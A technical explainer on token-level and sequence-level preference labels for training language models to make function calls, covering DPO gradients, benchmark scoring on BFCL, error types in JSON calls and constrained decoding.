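# Token-level and sequence-level preference data for training language models to make function calls

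## What is a preference label, and what can it be attached to?

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers connect models to other software by having them write function calls, which much of the literature calls tool calls. A function call is a short text, usually in the JSON data format, that names a function and supplies its arguments for a program to execute. One way to make a model better at writing these calls is to train it on preference labels, which are judgements that one output is better than another. Whoever builds the training data has to decide how much text each label covers, which could be an entire conversation, one call, or a single token within a call. This choice matters more for function calls than for essays or chat, because one wrong token can make a call fail, and a call that runs without error can still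 do the wrong thing.

### How a model writes a call, and how a program checks it

Suppose a user asks for three days of weather in Paris, France. Along with the request the model receives a schema, the machine-readable description of a function's name, its parameters, their types and which of them a call must include. Here the schema describes one function, `get_weather`, with a text parameter `city` and an integer parameter `days`, both required. The correct call is

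```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "days": 3}}
```

and a plausible wrong one is

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris, Texas", "days": 3}}
```

The model writes neither line in one go. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a decoding rule picks one, and the pick becomes part of the text on which the next probabilities depend. The probability of the whole call is the product of these steps:

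$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities, $x$ for the prompt (request and schema together), $y$ for the call, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that position, and $T$ for the number of tokens. The two weather calls are identical up to the comma after "Paris". One then continues with " France" and the other with " Texas" (tokenizers differ, but take each to be a single token), after which the text is the same again. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TTPA*, point out that the leading candidates at a position often have nearly equal probabilities, so that decoding may land on either, and that in a tool call one bad pick can be enough to sink the whole thing.

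A program can check the generated call in several ways. Parsing comes first and tests whether the text is valid JSON, so a call with a missing brace is rejected at this step. Schema validation then compares the call with the function's description, and `"days": "three"` fails because the schema requires an integer. Matching compares the name and arguments with answers that the test's builders accepted in advance. Execution runs the call and compares the output or resulting state with what was expected.

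The Texas call parses and fits the schema. It also runs without an error, because Texas has a Paris and the weather service returns a forecast for it. You can find the mistake only by comparing the call with what the user wanted. When researchers use such an output as the rejected half of a pair, they call it a hard negative, meaning a wrong output that is plausible and often valid under the schema.

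Matching usually compares abstract syntax trees (ASTs) rather than raw text. A parser turns the call into a tree of function name, parameters and values, which drops punctuation and spacing (*Reasoning through Exploration*, 2025), so a stray space between arguments doesn't affect the match. Matching is much stricter about values. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 4.5 million tool-calling pairs, gives the example of a request for the price of Bitcoin where the correct call has `"usd"` and the rejected one has `"USD"`, with everything else the same. A case-sensitive service would refuse the second. However, the schema gives `"usd"` only as a default value, so whether the call fails depends on the service. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks measure agreement with a reference call and may reject valid alternatives.

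### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Researchers mostly compare models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a benchmark of single and parallel calls in several programming languages, using functions that experts selected and users contributed. It checks calls mainly by AST matching and also tests whether a model abstains when no function fits. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark, reproduces an item of the kind checked by executing the call. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema requires integers `n` and `k` and a decimal number `p`, and the accepted call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A call with `n` and `k` swapped would still satisfy the schema.

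Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the benchmark, has expanded it in stages. Its package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists a first version with simple, multiple and parallel calls, a second with "live" data from companies and open-source contributors, and a third with multi-turn conversations. In July 2025, Gorilla announced version 4, which added web search, memory management and format sensitivity. That version was still in use in November 2026, when Pötzsch and colleagues reported their results on it.

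*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) counts 4,423 items in version 3: 1,150 single-turn items from experts, 1,351 from users, 800 multi-turn items and 1,122 that measure hallucination. The hallucination items present irrelevant functions and pass any model that makes no call, so a model too weak to call anything does well on them. The paper takes plain averages of its groups, but the official overall score for version 4 uses a different formula, as *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes. Two papers' "overall" numbers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version and the same formula.

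BFCL's verdicts are reproducible but can be wrong. *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because the matcher is deterministic. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had experts review 200 verdicts from BFCL version 4, and the experts disagreed with 40 of them. In one batch of 50 multi-turn tasks, the benchmark failed 25, 20 of them because the simulated world's final state didn't match the expected one. Some of these mismatches were real omissions, and others were due to punctuation or irrelevant details. The audit covered one model on BFCL, and Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues have a rival benchmark to offer, so the 20% disagreement rate is a reason for caution but not an estimate of BFCL's general error rate.

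In two of the four multi-turn categories, at some point the user has left out a value or a needed function is missing, and the model should ask. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips that turn. When they added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on those two categories and on the matching items with nothing missing. Its accuracy at deciding when to act showed no detectable change. A training method that only makes a model more likely to call functions could therefore raise its scores on these items, so the single-turn scores are better evidence of whether finer preferences fix wrong tokens.

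### From correct examples to preference pairs

The usual first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce correct outputs. For one example the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, whose subject is the extraction of structured records from text, use this form and count only the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt. Every answer token has the same weight in the sum, a closing brace as much as " France".

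SFT gives a model some signal that ranks a valid call above a plausible bad one, although Pötzsch and colleagues argue that it gives none. The probabilities at a position add up to one, so raising the probability of " France" takes probability away from the alternatives, and " Texas" loses a lot if it started with a lot. But SFT data don't record the wrong calls a model is prone to make.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winning and losing. In the weather example, $y_w$ is the call with the French location and $y_l$ is the call with the Texan one. Preference training began with people comparing answers to open-ended requests. For function calls, a reference answer often replaces the human judge, because a program can detect when a call differs from it.

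To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how labels arise. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output has a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for how good it is as an answer to $x$, and that the probability of preferring one output to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

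Here $\succ$ means "is better than" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward difference of 2 gives about 88%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalized problem has an exact solution:

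$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula $\pi^*$ is the best possible model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, normally the product of SFT), $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

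$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output and hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the observed labels as probable as possible yields the DPO loss. It is easiest to read in two steps. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the change that training has made to the log-probability of an output $y$:

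$$h_\theta(y) = \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The margin of a pair is $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$: how much more the trained model favours the chosen output over the rejected one than the reference model does. For a dataset of $N$ pairs with margins $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma(\beta\, m_i)$$

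Each margin starts at zero, and the loss falls as the margins grow.

For example, suppose the reference model gives " France" a probability of 0.5 and " Texas" 0.4, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1 while leaving every other token's probability unchanged. The margin is then $\ln(0.8/0.5) - \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 1.86$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on this pair drops from 0.693 to about 0.605. If training instead changed the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.05, the margin and loss would be the same, even though the correct token would be less likely than before training.

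The probability of a call is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly writes DPO's reward as a sum with one term per token. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as a separate decision and derives a token-level version of DPO, in which the model's scores for the next token act as estimates of how good each choice is. In both cases the preference label still applies to whole outputs, because the judge compared two complete outputs. Credit for individual tokens remains implicit, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts it.

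### How much text a label covers

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts preference labels into token, step, sentence and turn levels, where "sentence" confusingly means a complete response. For function calls, the call itself and the fields inside it are also natural units to label.

| Unit | What the judge assesses | On the weather request |
|---|---|---|
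| Trajectory | Everything from the request to the final reply, including calls and their results | The exchange that ends with the forecast for France beats the one that ends with the forecast for Texas |
| Turn or step | One full response to the user (turn), or one action within it (step) | Looking up France beats looking up Texas; the written summary that follows is another step with its own label |
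| Whole call | The complete JSON text | The call with "Paris, France" is chosen, the call with "Paris, Texas" rejected |
| Field | The function name or one argument | `get_weather` right, `days` right, `city` wrong |
| Token | One token, given the text before it | " Texas" wrong after `"city": "Paris,`; the tokens around it right |

With a single call, the upper rows are nearly equivalent, but they differ once a model can recover from a mistake. Suppose it looks up Paris, Texas, sees from the result that this is the wrong Paris, looks up Paris, France, and answers correctly. A trajectory label marks every call as good, including the one for Texas. Pötzsch and colleagues report that, in the conversations from which they built their dataset, some calls in successful trajectories were wrong at first and the model corrected them after feedback from the tool. Conversely, Liu and colleagues warn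 that training may treat good turns in a losing conversation as bad.

Fine labels determine coarse ones, at least roughly, since one wrong token in an argument makes the call wrong. The reverse does not hold, because a label marking the whole Texas call as wrong does not identify which part is at fault. A *pair* provides more information. Comparing the two calls reveals the first divergence, the first token position at which they differ, which here is also the only one. The label on the whole call therefore locates the error at " Texas", just as a token label would. This works only for pairs that differ in one place. If the rejected call had also asked for five days, the label would not show which of the two errors mattered, or whether both did. So the way someone builds a pair may matter as much as the unit to which the label officially belongs.

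A fine-grained scorer does not make for fine-grained labels either. Huang and colleagues give each argument 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and average over the arguments, so the Texas call earns 0.5 for its values. They then add this to the scores for other kinds of error, each with its own weight:

$$F(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \omega_i\, \delta_i(c)$$

where $c$ is the call, $H$ the number of error types, $\delta_i(c)$ the score for type $i$ and $\omega_i$ its weight. The judgement began at the level of fields and ends as one number for one call. That number serves to pick the chosen and rejected calls, and the information about *which* argument failed does not reach the loss.

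### Three meanings of "token-level"

Papers use "token-level" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Taken literally, token-level preference data consists of labels on individual tokens. For example, a person or program marks " Texas" as wrong given the text before it and the other tokens as right, and the loss uses those marks position by position.

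Token-level *sampling* is a way of making the candidates for a pair. In TTPA, Huang and colleagues' method, the model writes a call, and the method may replace a token with a lower-ranked one whose probability is within a small threshold $\epsilon$ of the top token's. It changes only a few tokens at a time. If " France" had probability 0.45 and " Texas" 0.41, a threshold of 0.1 would allow either token and produce both of our calls. The scorer then rates each complete call, so the label covers the whole call even though the candidates were made by varying individual tokens. Huang and colleagues made 8,550 preference pairs this way, with 114 functions, and used ordinary DPO for training.

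A token-weighted *objective* keeps the label on the whole response, without marking any token as right or wrong, and changes the loss so that some tokens count more than others. TAB-PO adds an SFT-like term to the preference loss for tokens in the correct output that the model is unsure about. " France" at a probability of 0.5 might receive the extra term, while a brace that the model already predicts with near certainty would not. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several related methods. TIS-DPO estimates a weight for each token by comparing probabilities from contrasting models, SparsePO learns a mask over the tokens during training, and D²PO gives tokens less weight the later they appear.

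Most published work described as token-level either samples pairs at the token level or weights tokens unequally, and nearly all the methods that Liu and colleagues classify as token-level derive their weights or rewards from coarser labels. The evidence for sampling and for weighting has to be judged separately. If a model improves after token-level sampling, the likely cause is that the rejected calls were closer to the model's real mistakes, and the result doesn't show whether unequal weights would have helped. Similarly, a gain from reweighting a fixed set of pairs is not evidence for any way of sampling them. Neither kind of experiment tests whether labeling individual tokens helps. Some methods change both the sampling and the weighting. TAB-PO, for example, builds rejected outputs that differ from the correct ones in only a few tokens and also alters the loss, so its advantage over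 plain SFT could come from either change. Only a comparison on identical pairs can isolate the effect of the weighting.

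## Which mistakes in a function call can be traced to particular tokens?

A workable rule for labeling tokens is to mark as wrong the first token that makes a correct call impossible, meaning that no acceptable call begins with the text up to and including that token. On the weather request, `"city": "Paris,` can still be continued into a correct call but `"city": "Paris, Texas` can't, so " Texas" is the wrong token. If the marker that ends the output counts as a token, every wrong output contains exactly one such token.

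### Six errors on one call

Huang and colleagues, whose TTPA method appeared above, sort the errors in a single call into six types. The table applies the rule to each type. Its last column gives the first check that the call fails: parsing, schema validation or comparison with accepted answers.

| Error | What the model writes | Blamed token | First check to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | `"days": 3}` and then nothing | The end marker, where a second `}` belongs | Parsing |
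| Wrong function name | `"name": "get_forecast"` | `forecast`, where `weather` belongs | Schema validation |
| Missing required parameter | `{"city": "Paris, France"}}` | The first `}`, where a comma belongs | Schema validation |
| Wrong parameter name | `{"town": "Paris, France"` | `town`, where `city` or `days` belongs | Schema validation |
| Wrong type | `"days": "3"` | The quotation mark before the 3 | Schema validation |
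| Wrong value | `"Paris, Texas"` | ` Texas`, where ` France` belongs | Comparison |

In half the rows, the token that makes the call incorrect is a punctuation mark or the end marker. The tokens of a call therefore can't be neatly divided into critical tokens, which decide whether the call is correct, and scaffolding tokens, which hold the structure together (braces, commas, colons and quotation marks).

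Omissions are awkward to trace because everything the model wrote also occurs in the correct call. When the model leaves out `days`, the error falls on a closing brace that would have been correct one argument later. It can also fall on a comma. If the user wanted 30 days and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a call that begins `{"days": 3,` went wrong at the comma, where the 0 should have been. A label on such a token is meaningful only together with the schema and the text before it. A training method that gives all punctuation a low weight would discount the token where an omission happens.

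Surplus text is easier to trace to particular tokens. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) adds redundant parameters and chatty introductions to the list of errors and gives an example of each. Our call has all its arguments after `"days": 3`, so a comma there already makes the call wrong, whatever parameter the model then invents.

One mistake can fit several error categories. A call with `town` in place of `city` both lacks a required parameter and contains an unexpected one. *Live API-Bench* (2025), which takes its error categories from BFCL's analysis script, checks them in a fixed order and records only the first that applies. It therefore counts this call as a missing parameter, and it does not record value errors in any call that failed an earlier check.

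A wrong token also changes what the model should write next. Suppose `get_forecast` does exist and takes a `place` argument. Once the model has chosen that function, it should write `place`, even though the reference call uses `city`. Marking every token that differs from the reference as wrong would count one bad choice more than once.

### Mistakes that resist a local label

When the model is wrong about whether or when to call a function, the rule still picks out a token, but labeling that token isn't very useful. For example, if the user writes "thanks, that's all" and the model looks up the weather again, the rule picks out the opening brace, because no acceptable reply starts with a call. The same brace opens every correct call, though, and the text after it may be flawless. The label also doesn't suggest a replacement, since a good reply could begin with many different words. *PluginEval*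 (2026), a diagnostic benchmark for function calling, counts needless calls as a separate error type and judges each query as a whole.

Mistakes are harder to trace to particular tokens when the user leaves out required information. If the user asks for three days of weather without naming a city, the model should ask which city. If it instead fills in "Paris, France", its mistake begins at the opening brace, because it shouldn't have started a call at all. An annotator would probably mark "Paris" because the model invented it, but any other city would also be wrong there, and training against "Paris" only makes cities such as "London" more likely. For decisions about whether to make a call, *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) trains on preferences between whole responses.

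When a request needs several calls, a model can also make them in the wrong order. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) checks whether each call's function exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, whether the user or an earlier call has already supplied the values, and whether the values are right. The models it tested failed most often by using a value that neither the user nor an earlier call had supplied. For example, if asked for the weather at the user's next meeting, a model might call `get_weather` before checking the calendar. If it guesses the city correctly, the call is identical to the one it should have made after checking.

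A value can also be wrong only because of an earlier call. For example, a weather service may require a station number, and the model wrongly looks up the station for "Paris, Texas", then copies the number it receives into the next call. A comparison with the reference marks the digits as wrong, but training on that label would discourage the model from copying results, which it did correctly. The token to correct is " Texas" in the first call, which a judge who sees only the second call cannot find.

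A model can also omit whole function calls by stopping too soon. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025) analysed the errors of four models and found that all of them tended to stop calling functions before they had gathered everything they needed. This mistake can be traced to the first token of the final answer, where the model should have started another call.

### Correct calls that look different

The rule refers to all acceptable calls, but a program usually has one reference answer. Consider this call:

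```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"days": 3, "city": "Paris, Texas"}}
```

The order of keys in a JSON object carries no meaning, so putting `days` first is harmless. A plain text comparison with the reference nevertheless finds the first divergence at `days` and never gets to the real error. Comparing the call with every acceptable answer fixes this. If $A$ is the set of acceptable calls and $d(y, a)$ is the position of the first divergence between the output $y$ and an acceptable call $a$, the blamed position is

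$$t^*(y) = \max_{a \in A} d(y, a)$$

The call first diverges at `days` when compared with the reference that puts `city` first, and at " Texas" when compared with the equally good call that puts `days` first. The later position is the right one to blame. The formula also shows that leaving an acceptable call out of the answer key $A$ can only move the blame earlier, onto a token that was fine.

Answer keys can easily be incomplete because the same argument can be expressed in more than one way. A service may accept both "Paris, FR" and "Paris, France", and omitting an optional parameter may have the same effect as passing its default value. BFCL's answer key lists the accepted values for each field, but Huang and colleagues found a valid call that it omits.

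The same characters can also be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, `get_weather` might be `get` plus `_weather`, or `get_` plus `weather`. A model can produce either split, but a program that tokenizes the reference gets only one, so a token-by-token comparison can show a difference between two identical calls. Lee (2026) ran into this problem in *Repair, Not Improvement* when working out which tokens could begin a name from a list of functions, and had to allow each name both with and without a leading space.

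Comparing parsed fields, as BFCL's matcher does, avoids most of these problems because key order and token splits don't affect the result. According to *bfcl guide*, a walkthrough on a personal site, the matcher also rejects arguments that the schema doesn't list, but it accepts some type differences, such as an integer where the schema specifies a decimal number.

The result shows which fields are wrong, and a program can map those fields back to tokens. It records where each field begins and ends in the text, finds the tokens that cover the failing field, and marks the first one that differs from every accepted value. A missing field has no text, so the program has to mark the brace that closed the arguments too early. Output that doesn't parse has no fields to compare, so the program can only mark the position where parsing failed.

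### How constrained decoding works

Software can rule out some of these errors without any training. In constrained decoding, an engine converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are valid calls. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The engine works out from the text so far which tokens could come next in a valid call.
2. It masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
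3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The decoding rule picks a token, the engine updates its position in the grammar, and the cycle repeats until the call is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking and rescaling as a formula. In the notation used above it is

$$\pi_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[y_t \in V_C(y_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

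where $V_C(y_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows after $y_{<t}$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose that after `"days": ` the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.55, the digit 5 a probability of 0.05, and a quotation mark 0.40. The schema requires an integer, so the engine masks the quotation mark. The total probability of the allowed tokens, $Z_t$, is 0.60, and the probability of 3 rises to about 0.92. After `"city": "Paris,` the schema requires only text. " France" and " Texas" are both text, so $Z_t$ is 1 and the probabilities don't change.

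The same reasoning applies to the other errors in the table. An engine that fully enforces the schema masks the closing brace until `days` has appeared, and it masks `town` because the schema has no such parameter. This prevents every error that parsing or schema validation would catch. When the schema offers several functions, the mask guarantees a name from the list, but not the right one. *Brief Is Better* (2026) forced two small models to choose among the listed functions. Without reasoning first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked a wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%. After 32 tokens of reasoning, the forced choice was always right, and all the remaining failures were in the arguments.

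In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured Llama models on BFCL version 3 with and without their engine. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Valid calls, no mask | Correct calls, no mask | Correct share of the valid calls, no mask | Correct calls with mask (all valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 28% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 81% | 77.8% |
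| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 89% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 88% | 86.4% |

The gains are large, and they come from the mask making every call valid. With the mask, the share of all calls that are correct is near, or somewhat below, the share of valid calls that were correct without it. The mask makes the model's choices readable but does little to improve them. With the 70B model, about one call in seven is still wrong in ways that no parser or schema validator can detect.

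### How reliable the masks are

Engines don't always enforce the whole schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on thousands of real schemas. On schemas for function calls, a small Llama model without any mask produced valid output for 90%. With the open-source engines, the output was valid for 93% to 98% of the schemas each engine accepted. OpenAI's and Gemini's engines reached 100%, but they accepted only 89% and 86% of the schemas. On the hardest set from GitHub, the Llama model produced valid output for 13% of the schemas without a mask and 41% with the best open-source engine. Some of the eng 

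ines' failures were timeouts. In others, the engine let invalid output through or blocked valid output. The tested versions are nearly two years old, so the ranking may have changed.

Researchers have disagreed about whether masking makes answers worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the mask permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and any preceding reasoning are held fixed. Under these conditions, masking divides the answer's probability by the product of the $Z_t$ at each step, none of which exceeds 1. Their experiments on eleven open models agree with the proof.

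However, masking could still turn an answer that a person would consider right into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would write "89,000" where the grammar allows only digits. With the comma masked, it might continue to "890000". The proof still holds in this case because it counts "89,000" as wrong from the start.

Most of the measured drop in scores comes from asking for a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that the request alone lowered open-weight models' scores in mathematics, science and logic by 3.9 percentage points on average, and that masking lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the request. None of these tasks involved function calls, where a mask can restrict which actions are possible as well as how the model writes them.

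A badly placed mask can stop a model from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a production system that required the model's final answer to follow a JSON schema. The engine applied that schema from the first token, which blocked the marker that opens a tool call, and several models stopped calling tools even though their output remained valid. Letting the model finish its calls before applying the schema to the final answer restored tool calling. XGrammar-2 similarly lets the model write freely until it opens a call, then imposes the chosen function's schema.

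A mask can also make a model worse at declining to call a function, even when it allows that option. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, small Qwen models had to choose between ten function names and "None". Compared with free generation, restricting the output to these eleven options improved the choice of function on requests that needed one. On requests that needed none, it lowered accuracy in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. The mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but in 545 of those cases the freely generated output had contained no readable answer.

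Required parameters create a similar hazard. Suppose a model is about to close the arguments without `days` because the user never gave a number. The mask forbids the closing brace, so the model has to write some number. Validation would have caught the omission, but the call with a guessed number runs without an error. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this combination of a wrong answer and a valid schema as the main worry with small models.

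### Where format still deserves preference data

If a reliable mask will be running when the model is in use, it will already prevent missing braces, wrong types and invented parameter names, so the model doesn't need preference pairs that teach it to avoid them. Yet methods for building pairs can penalize these errors most heavily. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a missing brace lowers a call's score to 0, while a wrong city lowers it only to 0.9.

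Many models already make few format errors. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) found no malformed JSON from any model it tested, and wrong parameters were the most common error in the successful fine-tuned ones. In ComplexFuncBench's analysis, value errors made up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's mistakes. *LongFuncEval* (2025) found that weaker models still make format errors, and make them more often as the context gets longer. Some training on format therefore makes sense for those models, and for services whose schemas the engine doesn't support.

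It may also reduce the accuracy lost to masking. Lee measured how much probability the models had placed on forbidden first tokens. The accuracy loss was unrelated to this probability below about 0.48 and grew steeply with it above that level. A model that already puts most of its probability on permitted tokens therefore has little to gain from more format pairs. The preference budget is better used on errors that pass every mask: a plausible wrong value, the wrong function from the list, or a call made when the model should have asked.

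## How does a label on a whole call change the probability of each token?

A label on a whole call affects DPO training through one number, the margin, which is a sum with one term for each token. Looking at each term separately shows how the label affects " France", " Texas" and the closing braces.

### The gradient as a sum over tokens

A training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair with margin $m$, the DPO loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient is

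$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each of these log-probabilities is a sum over tokens. Write $g^w_t = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$ for the gradient of the chosen call's token at position $t$, and $g^l_t$ for the same quantity in the rejected call. As Fodeh and colleagues show, the gradient becomes

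$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} g^w_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} g^l_t\Big]$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two calls. Each step pushes every token of the chosen call up and every token of the rejected call down, in each case given the text before it. The factor in front is the same for all of them. With $\beta = 0.1$ it starts at 0.05 and shrinks slowly as the margin grows.

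Let $d$ be the position of the first divergence. Before $d$, the two calls have the same tokens following the same text, so $g^w_t = g^l_t$ and the terms cancel. In the weather pair, this cancels the terms for every token up to and including the comma after "Paris". The pair therefore gives no direct help if the model was unsure whether to write `get_weather`, a gap that Fodeh and colleagues also point out. The probability of `get_weather` may still shift, because the update changes weights that the model uses for every prediction.

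After the divergence, the calls are again the same, token for token, but the terms no longer cancel. One `3` follows "Paris, France" and the other follows "Paris, Texas", so the model computes the two predictions from different text and their gradients differ. DPO therefore raises the probability of `"days": 3` after " France" and lowers it after " Texas", although the user asked for three days.

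*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem in mathematics, where a rejected solution often contains correct arithmetic that DPO penalizes along with the mistake. *TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism interventions, likewise warns that gradients on irrelevant tokens can damage well-formed text.

### Gradient dilution

Fodeh and colleagues use the term "gradient dilution" for this effect, in which training signal goes to tokens that don't decide whether the output is correct. They sort the tokens from the first divergence onward into critical tokens and all others, and argue that the others dominate because they far outnumber the critical ones. In the two extraction datasets they used, critical tokens made up 20.0% and 13.4% of the correct outputs. But these percentages are of the whole output, including the tokens before the divergence, which cancel out,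 so they don't measure the share of critical tokens among those that affect the update.

Counting tokens also ignores how strongly the loss affects each one. The model gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of $\ln p_i$ is $1 - p_i$ for the token's own logit and $-p_j$ for every other logit $z_j$, so raising $\ln p_i$ raises the token's own logit and lowers the others. The absolute values of these gradients add up to $2(1-p_i)$, a quantity that Dutulescu and colleagues use in their method. For a brace with probability 0.99, the total is only 0.02.

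At the first divergence, both calls in the pair have the same token probabilities. The $p_j$ terms therefore cancel, leaving a push of $+1$ on " France" and $-1$ on " Texas", or 2 in total, however likely either token was.

Suppose ten more tokens follow the divergence in each call. These 20 tokens make up 91% of the 22 in the update. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, their pushes total 0.4, compared with 2 at the divergence, so they contribute 17% of the total push. If it gives each a probability of 0.90, their pushes total 4, or two thirds of the total.

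Dilution should therefore be mild once SFT has made the rest of the call nearly certain. It should be much worse when the mistake comes early and a long free-text argument follows, such as the body of an email. This calculation covers only the logits, and the effect on the weights also depends on how much the gradients from different positions reinforce each other. Fodeh and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that a visible share still went to punctuation and field names under DPO and several variants.

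The margin can have the same problem. Suppose training lowers the probability of `3` after "Paris, Texas" from 0.95 to 0.50 and changes nothing else. The margin grows by $\ln(0.95/0.50) \approx 0.64$ and the loss falls, but the model is as likely as before to pick the wrong Paris.

### How the correct token can become less likely

Likelihood erosion is a fall in the probability of correct tokens while the margin still improves. Let the reference model give " France" a probability of 0.40 and " Texas" 0.35, and suppose that training moves these to 0.36 and 0.10 and leaves the other positions alone. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

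$$m = \ln\frac{0.36}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.35} \approx -0.105 + 1.253 \approx 1.15$$

and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.637. The other candidates at this position have meanwhile gone from 0.25 to 0.54 between them. If most of that belongs to " Ontario" (there is a Paris there too), a decoder that always takes the likeliest token used to write the right city and now writes a wrong one.

The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which sending the rejected output's probability to zero optimizes the loss regardless of what happens to the chosen output's probability.

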